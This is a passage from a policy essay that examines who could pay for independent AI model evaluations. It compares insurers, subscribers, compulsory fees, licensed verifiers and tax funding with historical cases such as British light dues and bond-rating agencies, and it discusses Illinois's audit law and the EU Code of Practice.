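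Free-riding is less of a problem when a few insurers have much of the market. Suppose the ratings cost $50 million a year and reduce claims by $500 million. An insurer with a fifth of the market saves $100 million, so it would gain even if it paid the whole bill. An insurer with 2 per cent of the market saves only $10 million and would prefer to let others pay. Competition may eventually force both to pass their savings on to drivers as lower premiums, which weakens the incentive to fund ratings. Even so, insurers have funded the Institute for more than sixty years.

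### Subscribers and investors

*Consumer Reports*, an American magazine and website founded in 1936, gets much of its money from subscribers. It takes no advertising from the companies whose products it tests, and it buys those products in shops. A subscriber who avoids a bad washing machine can save far more than the price of a subscription. Some people read it for free through a friend or a library, but enough have paid to keep it going.

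An AI evaluator could use the same method on released models. If 100,000 subscribers shared the cost of a $2 million test, each would pay $20. But subscribers, like business customers, would probably care more about mistakes and data leaks than about whether a model helps criminals. The evaluator would also still need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

Bond investors stopped paying for most ratings in the 1970s, when the main agencies began charging issuers. In a 2010 history of the agencies, the economist Lawrence White suggests that one reason may have been cheap photocopying, which let investors copy the agencies' rating manuals. The collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970 may also have made issuers more willing to pay for ratings, to prove that they could repay their debts.

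Investor-paid ratings survived on a small scale and may have improved issuer-paid ones. Han Xia's *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more responsive to the risk of default after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same company. Earlier research had found the opposite when Fitch, another agency paid by issuers, gained market share. Xia argues that Egan-Jones's coverage made Standard & Poor's more worried about its reputation.

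Egan-Jones may have chosen to rate companies whose Standard & Poor's ratings were about to change anyway, so it is less certain that its coverage caused the changes. But if Xia is right, a small evaluator with a different source of money can improve a whole market. In the honesty condition, such an evaluator raises *p*, the chance that someone exposes a soft report. Fazeli found that investors sometimes want inflated ratings too, so an AI evaluator that depended on investors in AI companies would also have reason to be lenient.

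### When outsiders keep paying

| Evaluator | Who paid at first | Who paid later | Main reason it lasted or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's Register | Underwriters and other subscribers | Mostly shipowners | Subscriptions could not cover better surveys |
| Underwriters Laboratories | Fire insurers | Manufacturers | Manufacturers wanted the label |
| TÜV boiler association | Boiler owners | Owners and manufacturers | An explosion harmed the owner as well |
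| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Car insurers | Car insurers | Free ratings can reduce insurers' claims |
| *Consumer Reports* | Subscribers | Mainly subscribers | Readers save money on their own purchases |
| Main bond-rating agencies | Investors | Issuers | Issuers wanted ratings, and copying may have reduced sales |

Outsiders are most likely to keep paying when a few of them have a lot at stake, as large car insurers do. Frequent, easily measured losses also help, because they let the payers see whether the evaluations work. Either the evaluator must also be able to keep its results from people who have not paid, or the payers must gain from giving the results away.

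The table also shows a risk for AI evaluators that insurers fund at first. Once insurers reward a good grade with a lower premium, a company has a reason to pay for its own evaluation. The insurers can then stop paying, which leaves the evaluator dependent on money from the companies it evaluates.

### Insurance for AI agents

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) sets a standard for AI agents, tests systems against it and offers insurance. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune (2025)). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements in six areas, including security, reliability and effects on society (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). The terms of the insurance depend on the audit results, according to the promotional newsletter Why You Should Join.

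ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first customer for AIUC's agent insurance. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from "hallucinations", which are false statements that a model presents as fact. ElevenLabs' customers would notice and complain about both. In a statement quoted by InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs describes the AIUC-1 certificate and the insurance as a way to reassure businesses that use its agents.

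Combining tests with insurance should make the tests stricter. An accountant who writes a lenient SOC 2 report loses nothing when the client has a data breach, unless someone blames the report, whereas an insurer that accepts the report has to pay the claim. But traditional insurers back AIUC's policies, so they may lose more from a lenient audit than AIUC does. If AIUC earns most of its money from selling certificates and policies, it has some of the same incentives as a bond rater. It would have more reason to be strict if it had to cover a share of each claim.

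AIUC's investors also include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. His investment matters little when AIUC tests a small software company, but it would create a conflict of interest if AIUC tested Anthropic or a rival.

Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in 2026, plans to monitor every AI agent that a client runs and block harmful actions before they happen. It will insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This gives Harbor a reason to find faults, and constant monitoring suits software that changes every few weeks. However, Harbor has little reason to publish what it learns, since its records of which agents fail would help competitors set their prices.

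Insurers can afford to pay for tests for ordinary failures. Suppose an insurer covers 500 companies that use AI agents for customer service. Each has a 10 per cent chance of a $200,000 claim in a year, so the insurer expects 50 claims costing $10 million in total. If a $2 million test helped these companies prevent 30 per cent of the claims, the insurer would save $3 million, or $1 million after paying for the test. It would also have enough claims to see whether the test was working.

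Insurers could finance a free ranking of models, much as car insurers finance crash ratings. The companies they insure build on the same few models, so a developer that fixed a common fault would reduce claims across the market. But few insurers yet have enough AI business to make this worthwhile. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), the risk specialist Erin Kenneally says most companies have not bought a policy specifically for AI.

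### Excluding the risk instead of measuring it

Many insurers have stopped covering AI losses. Ordinary business policies used to cover some of these losses by default, because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American liability policies introduced optional wording that removes cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage and harm from advertising (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that similar exclusions are spreading to policies that cover professional mistakes.

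An insurer that has excluded AI losses no longer has a reason to pay for AI evaluation. But exclusions can create customers for specialists. Lyons compares them to the hacking exclusions that insurers introduced about twenty years ago, which led to a booming market in separate cyber insurance. Some British insurers already offer explicit cover for AI, while American ones remain focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. The insurer CFC, for example, has added AI to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

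Insurers that enter this market will need new tests. Kenneally says that standard cyber-security controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest in saying so, because her new company wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk. Still, insurers have too few past claims to set a sensible price from them.

Exclusions appeal to insurers partly because one fault can affect many clients at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products, producing thousands of identical claims. In its *Response to Consultation*, sent to an international financial regulator, AIUC agreed that the risks of using AI in finance include dependence on the same suppliers and correlated behaviour.

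Suppose our insurer's 500 clients all use the same model. If their failures are unrelated, the insurer will almost never face more than 80 claims in a year, or $16 million. If instead there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a single fault that affects every client, the insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in nine years out of ten and $100 million in the other.

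A $2 million test that halved the chance of this fault would save the insurer an average of $5 million a year, so the insurer has a reason to pay for it. But there would still be a 5 per cent chance of a $100 million bill, which could bankrupt a small insurer. Excluding the risk from its policies would remove it entirely and cost only the lost premiums. Larger insurers can spread such a loss more easily and buy their own insurance from reinsurers, so they are more likely to keep the risk and pay to measure it.

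### Disasters larger than the policy

Every liability policy has a limit, so insurers have much less reason to study a disaster whose cost far exceeds it. Suppose a developer has $50 million of cover, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. A $2 million test would halve that chance.

| | Expected loss each year without the test | Saving from the test |
|---|---|---|
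| Everyone affected | $10 million | $5 million |
| The insurer | $50,000 | $25,000 |

The test's benefit to society is two and a half times its cost, but the insurer would recover almost none of what it spent on the test. Raising the limit to $1 billion would increase the insurer's saving to $500,000, which still wouldn't cover the cost. Ten insurers with the same limit on ten similar developers could split the cost if one test served them all, but none would gain from paying for it alone.

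If courts make the developer pay for damage above the policy's limit, it has more to lose than its insurer. A very rich company might then buy the test for its own protection. But it can't lose more than it owns, and victims may struggle to prove which model helped the attacker. Tech Policy Press hopes insurers will offer lower premiums to developers that undergo credible evaluation, but accepts that the global nature of AI risks makes this difficult, so it calls for strong liability laws. Such laws would help most with disasters that victims can trace to a company that can pay for the damage.

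Brundage and colleagues propose that when governments buy AI, they should require frontier developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. They also want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude those risks. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, which would probably gain customers from the insurance requirement. The requirement would also give more insurers a stake in AI safety, but only up to the limits of their policies.

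In other dangerous industries, governments have often done more of the evaluation. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine examples, including aircraft certification and cyber-security at nuclear plants. Public bodies were more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm and where it was expensive to check a company's claims. Frontier AI has both features, and an insurer whose payout is capped at $50 million would have little reason to pay for the checks. The comparison does not establish, however, that public auditors did a better job.

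## Could a compulsory fee pay for AI evaluation, as light dues paid for lighthouses?

Customers and insurers have little reason to pay for some of the evaluations that would help the public most. A government could make developers pay instead, as English law made shipowners pay light dues. An Illinois law will require large AI developers to buy audits from 2028, and other governments are considering similar laws.

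The table compares British light dues with two AI schemes already adopted, a proposed fund, the fee that finances the PCAOB (the US inspector of auditors), and a tax-funded government evaluator. These schemes differ in who must pay, who picks the evaluator, who sets the fee, and who sees the report. A law can compel developers to pay and still let them pick the evaluator, set the fee, and decide who sees the report.

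| Scheme | Who must pay? | Who picks the evaluator? | Who sets the fee? | Who sees the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British light dues after 1898 | Ships using British ports | Nobody: Trinity House and two sister authorities ran the lights | A government department | Every ship in range |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The developer | The developer and the auditor | The public and state officials, with redactions |
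| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | The developer | The developer and the evaluator | The EU's AI Office, while the public may get a summary |
| AI Assessment Fund (proposed) | Developers that join | The fund | A fixed share of capital spending | The proposal does not specify |
| PCAOB fee | Companies listed in the United States | Nobody: the PCAOB inspects audit firms itself | The PCAOB, with the financial regulator's approval | The public, in part |
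| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The government | The government's budget | The government, while the public gets some findings |

### A duty to hire an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. The law broadly follows earlier ones in California and New York, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires an independent audit. The audit requirement begins in 2028 and applies to "large frontier developers". The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines these as companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

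The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which mostly means publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and following it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, but does not have to test any model. A developer that promised only weak tests could pass its audit by carrying them out. The Act does not require anyone to buy our $2 million test of whether a model helps attackers.

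The Act bars a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer chooses its auditor and can switch to another the next year. The Act also doesn't limit how much other work the auditor may sell to the developer. Gujarat's pollution auditors worked under much the same arrangement before the reforms, and many of their readings were false.

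Illinois does better on publication. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. An Illinois developer cannot refuse a test whose result it would have to publish, as the developer in our $2 million example did. State officials may also get only a redacted copy, but another clause exempts unredacted reports from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that officials will sometimes hold one.

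The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit costs $2 million, skipping the first one could be cheaper than buying it, even if the state catches every violation, though failing to publish the report might count as another violation. A large developer would probably not want to be known for ignoring a safety law, so concern for its reputation may do more than the fine to make it comply.

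### Europe's exceptions

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring the tests that outsiders need. Signing is voluntary, but according to Brundage and colleagues, regulators presume that developers who follow the Code are complying with the EU's AI law. Its safety chapter matters only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

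Developers that sign the Code must have independent outsiders test their models for serious risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. They should give these evaluators enough time and suitable access, which can include access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most tests. Developers need permission to record or study what the evaluators type, which helps keep test questions secret.

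An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the developer for its finances, operations or management. A strict reading could exclude an evaluator that earns a fifth of its income from one developer. The Code does not set a maximum share.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the full process. The developer has to show that the new model creates no materially different danger, scores no higher on relevant tests, and has no known differences that would add to the risk. This saves developers from paying for the same work twice, but they make the comparison themselves.

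The other exception applies when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must contact the evaluators it identifies. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. Developers may need this exception often because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

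The Code sets no minimum price, so if every qualified evaluator wants $2 million and the developer offers $500,000, it is unclear whether the developer has searched hard enough. A single developer also has little reason to pay for training more evaluators, because its rivals could hire them. A common fund could pay for the training and give developers less excuse to use this exception.

In August 2026 the Commission gained powers to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the Code as of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. The law still applies to models they sell in the EU, but they must show in some other way that they comply.

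### A fund that hires the evaluators

The fund described by Tech Policy Press in July 2025 would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. Each company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05 per cent. The fund would select and pay the evaluators and move them between companies after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

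The proposal estimates that each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which is 0.05 per cent of capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. But those spending figures appear to include all of each company's investment, while the fee applies only to spending on general-purpose AI. If that were half of the total, each company would pay about $5 million to $25 million.

At the proposed rate, every extra $100 billion of AI investment adds $50 million to the fund. A company that invested $200 billion in a year would owe $100 million, enough for fifty of our $2 million tests. Even at the original estimate, five companies would contribute between $50 million and $250 million a year. By comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's yearly funding at £66 million.

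Capital spending is a poor basis for the fee because many developers rent computers instead of buying them. A developer that rents from a cloud company generally records the rent as a running expense. The fee would then fall on the cloud company, which might not build frontier models, though it could pass the cost on. Charging for computing power, owned or rented, would treat developers more equally, but officials would find computing power harder to measure than capital spending, which appears in published accounts.

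The larger weakness is that the fund would be voluntary. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would be asked to convene the founding members and provide the first money. Each developer would gain from better testing methods and greater public trust whether or not it contributed, so each could hope its rivals would pay. A developer that disliked a report could also leave the fund. In its report on third-party assessment, the Forum calls for "sustainable funding models" but does not propose one, and its members would be the fund's main contributors.

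A law could make developers pay for audits without letting them choose the auditor. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, has suggested the rule "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Illinois could adopt it by having a state agency choose the auditor and send the developer the bill. The developer would lose its easiest way of punishing a harsh report, which is to hire a different auditor next time, and the state would not have to collect or manage a fund.

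Developers might object that an evaluator they did not choose could leak their secrets. A 2026 test by Brundage's organisation, AVERI, partly addresses this concern. Google loaded a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, into an encrypted computing environment, and AVERI added its questions. Both organisations had to approve the program before it ran. The setup prevented Google from seeing the questions and AVERI from copying the model.

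MINT Research reports that the encryption slowed computation by less than 5 per cent, and that most of the effort went into legal agreements and checking code. But AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped to verify that the environment was secure. The method also suits automated tests better than audits, because an auditor who interviews staff and reads internal documents will still learn secrets.

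### A fee for checking the auditors

Publicly traded companies in the United States already pay a compulsory fee to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron to inspect audit firms. Each company's fee depends mainly on its market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget, which limits how much the board can charge.

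The fee is collected much as light dues were at harbours. Under the board's rules, an audit firm may not give a company's accounts a clean opinion while the company's fee is overdue. A listed company needs that opinion, so it has a strong reason to pay. However, the fee pays only for checking the auditors. Companies still choose their auditors and pay them directly.

A compulsory fee to fund repeat tests would cost much less than one that paid for every evaluation, since repeating one in five $2 million evaluations would add an average of $400,000 per evaluation. But repeat tests alone would not make honesty profitable for a small evaluator, so the fee would work better if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

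Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They do not say that developers should finance it through a fee.

Illinois will charge its own fee from January 2027. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed an ownership statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the Act. The fee covers the state agency's expenses, such as handling accident reports. It does not pay for the audits, and the Act does not require the agency to repeat any of them. If the agency also had to repeat some audits, Illinois would have something close to the American accounting system, and a legal way to collect the money would already be in place.

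### Licensed verifiers

California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, creates a licence for "independent verification organizations", according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A state agency will license organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, and those that want to use the title must have the licence by 2028. But nobody has to hire them. Unlike a lighthouse patent, the licence carries no right to collect a toll, so the verifiers will earn a living only if customers, insurers or other governments ask for their reports.

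Other states are moving more cautiously. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five verifiers, and Ohio legislators have proposed a voluntary licence. Virginia has ordered officials to study whether such a system would be feasible and what effects it would have, according to DLA Piper (2026).

Two federal proposals would require large frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers. Under the draft Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, the federal government would license and supervise the verifiers. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require an assessment every six months. At $2 million an assessment, each developer would pay $4 million a year. Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict, including on audits, so developers would not necessarily have to pay for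 both a federal and a state audit.

A licence sets a minimum standard but does not stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier that meets it. Licensing can also raise prices if the government licenses only a few verifiers. Both problems would be smaller if the licensing body assigned verifiers to developers and published what they may charge.

*Key Institutional Considerations* also objects that most of these laws concern catastrophic risks and the companies that build frontier models, while the need for an outside check often depends on how someone uses a system. A business might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening may deserve an independent evaluation. The business should probably pay for that evaluation, because it chose the risky use. A fee on the developer would make customers who only draft emails share the cost.

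### Where is the port?

An agent could collect light dues because nearly every merchant ship had to enter a port. A government could collect a fee from AI developers at several points, though some developers would escape the fee at each one.

| Where the government collects | Who would pay | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to a market | Developers with customers there | Developers that sell elsewhere or use their models only internally |
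| Cloud computing | Developers that rent large amounts of computing power | Developers that own their computers or rent abroad |
| Public purchasing | Developers that sell to government | Developers that do not want government contracts |
| The stock market | Listed companies | Developers that remain private |

Market entry is the strongest of these because a developer needs customers, but its strength depends on the size of the market. A developer could in principle leave Illinois, with its nearly 13 million people, more easily than the United States or the EU, much as captains could choose another port. But the fee would have to be very large before a developer gave up either market to its rivals.

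Cloud companies could collect a fee on large training runs. Collection would be cheap because there are few such companies and they already bill their customers for computing. Trinity House similarly cut its costs by having one agent in a port collect for all its lights. But some of the largest cloud companies also build frontier models, so they would be collecting money from their rivals while reporting their own use.

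A government could charge developers a percentage of each public contract and use the money for published tests. This comes closest to a harbour duty, because a developer can avoid the charge by giving up the contract. It needs no new power to tax, but the developer may raise its price to cover the charge, in which case taxpayers would be paying for the evaluation without knowing it.

A computing threshold also lets some developers avoid audits. Illinois sets its threshold at 10^26 calculations. A developer that found a more efficient way of training could build an advanced model with half that many. It would not have to be audited, however dangerous the model was, unless another of its models passed the threshold. Brundage and colleagues warn against relying on one measure of computing power. They also point out that a narrow system could be dangerous in one field, such as biology, while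 scoring badly on general tests.

### Models that never call

Foreign ships that passed British lights without entering a British port paid nothing. Economists treated this as a reason for government to step in, but Coase asked which government they meant. Calling for government action does not settle who pays for a benefit that crosses borders. Norway could have made its own shipowners pay or sent money to the British lighthouse fund, or Britain could have covered the gap from its own taxes.

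A close equivalent in AI is a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. The developer may have no office, customers or income in the country where a criminal uses the model. Illinois could fine it but would struggle to collect. Brundage and colleagues describe the lack of outside assessment of Chinese frontier systems as a major gap. China restricts the export of some data, and the United States limits foreign access to AI-related data and technology, so even a willing developer might be unable to give a foreign evaluator access.

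A fund works much better than a duty to hire an auditor when a foreign developer is beyond the law's reach. If the law only requires developers to buy their own audits, nobody evaluates that developer. A fund can spend American or European developers' money on testing its model. Once the weights are public, evaluators do not need the developer's permission. They can test whether the model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, though they will not learn how the company protects its secrets or makes safety decisions.

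Developers that pay the fee would object to financing tests of a foreign rival that pays nothing. British shipowners might have objected in the same way to financing lights for passing foreign ships, but those lights also guided their own ships. A frontier developer gains less from learning that a competitor's model is dangerous, though it might welcome the bad publicity for the competitor. The tests mainly benefit the people whom criminals could attack with the model.

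A developer can keep its most capable model for its own research and sell only a weaker one. A fee on computing power would still cover the stronger model, but a fee on sales would not. Illinois covers some of these unsold models because the plan and audit it requires extend to a large developer's internal use. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of that use, normally every three months.

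### When the fee outgrows the work

Fixed tolls made some private lighthouse owners rich as trade grew. A fee of 0.05 per cent of capital spending could do the same for AI evaluators. Suppose the industry's capital spending rises from $100 billion to $400 billion, and the cost of evaluation doubles from $50 million to $100 million. The fee would then raise $200 million, twice what is needed. The evaluators would have little reason to save money, and developers could not refuse to pay.

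Illinois avoids this by starting from the cost. The agency estimates what the Act will cost to run, adds any shortfall from earlier years, and divides the total among the large developers. If the cost were $3 million and six developers paid equal shares, each would owe $500,000. The Act does not specify how to calculate the shares. This method lets the agency pass on whatever it spends, so someone else needs to approve its budget. A government department did this for British lighthouses, and the Securities and Exchange Commission does it for the PCAOB.

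Protected evaluators might also try to create more work for themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that lawmakers decide which systems need independent verification and that evaluators only apply those rules. Its reasons are political, mainly that evaluators might favour their own idea of which risks matter. There is also a commercial reason, because an evaluator that can declare a risk serious can require somebody to pay for studying it.

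A common fund could come to depend on its largest contributors. If one developer supplied 40 per cent of a voluntary fund, the administrators would worry about losing that developer, much as an evaluator worries about losing a client. If payment were compulsory, the developer could not threaten to leave. It could still lobby for a lower rate or for friendly administrators, but it would have to persuade lawmakers.

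Pooling money can also raise antitrust problems. Competitors that jointly decide which evaluators to hire might agree not to hire one that criticizes them. Tech Policy Press proposes independent management partly for this reason. A compulsory fee that a public body sets and spends would avoid most of the problem, because developers would be obeying a law and would have little to agree on among themselves.

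Small developers have the strongest complaint against a duty to buy an audit. A $2 million audit costs 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 20 per cent for one that earns $10 million. Brundage and colleagues warn that some start-ups might decide not to launch a product. Illinois protects small developers with its revenue threshold, but a company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million goes from owing nothing to having to buy the whole audit.

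British light dues dealt with this more smoothly. Coase lists exemptions for fishing vessels and very small ships, and the dues rose with a ship's size. A percentage fee on AI developers would likewise rise with the amount they invested. At 0.05 per cent, a company that invested $10 million would owe $5,000. Testing its model might take as long as testing a large developer's, and the large developers' fees would cover the rest of the cost.

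### Taxpayers or developers

There is a good case for funding tests of misuse from general taxation, because they protect people across the whole population and the government can tax all of them. Britain spends about £1 per resident each year on its AI Security Institute. A tax-funded evaluator does not need another contract from the developer. Taxation also avoids Samuelson's objection to tolls, since nobody has to pay a fee to enter the market, though at 0.05 per cent of capital spending the fee would deter few developers.

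Coase thought funding lighthouses through taxes would have made the service worse. Because shipowners paid for the lights, the government consulted a committee of shipowners, insurers and cargo owners about the budget and any new lights. Committee members would probably support a new light only if it was worth more to them than it cost. If taxpayers paid instead, Coase expected the committee to disappear and the Treasury to interfere more.

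He was following Leonard Courtney, an economist and member of Parliament, who told the House of Commons in 1898 that shipowners were "extremely jealous of the expenditure". Courtney feared that without their scrutiny, the public would demand too many lights after every great disaster at sea. A government might well spend badly on AI evaluation after a disaster. For example, it might pay for years of tests for the kind of attack that had just happened and neglect the kind that would happen next.

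This argument is much weaker for AI developers than for shipowners. A shipowner who complained about waste still wanted the light to work, because his ships depended on it. A developer that complains about the cost of evaluation may want a cheaper evaluation, an easier one, or none. Its scrutiny could uncover real waste, but would also create pressure to cut the most searching tests, which are often the most expensive. The British committee only gave advice, and a government department made the decisions. An AI fund would need at least that much independence from the companies that paid for it.

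Tax funding also puts pressure on evaluators, because a government buys AI, may want to use it for defence, and often wants its own country's companies to succeed. Brundage and colleagues observe that government evaluators tend to specialise in risks that match national priorities, and that governments seldom publish much about their assessments, though Britain is a partial exception. The public may therefore learn less from a tax-funded test than from one funded by a donor.

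Government evaluators nevertheless have some advantages over private ones. They can use secret intelligence about weapons and hackers, and a law can let them enter a company uninvited. A government can also pay private evaluators with tax money, and if it gave up control over what they publish, it could support work on risks outside its own priorities.

A committee like Coase's would be more useful in AI if it represented the people who rely on evaluations. Hospitals, banks and insurers would notice wasteful spending and object to weak tests, but they would still focus mostly on dangers that could cost them money. The government would probably have to appoint someone to represent other people at risk, such as residents of a town whose water supply an attacker might target.
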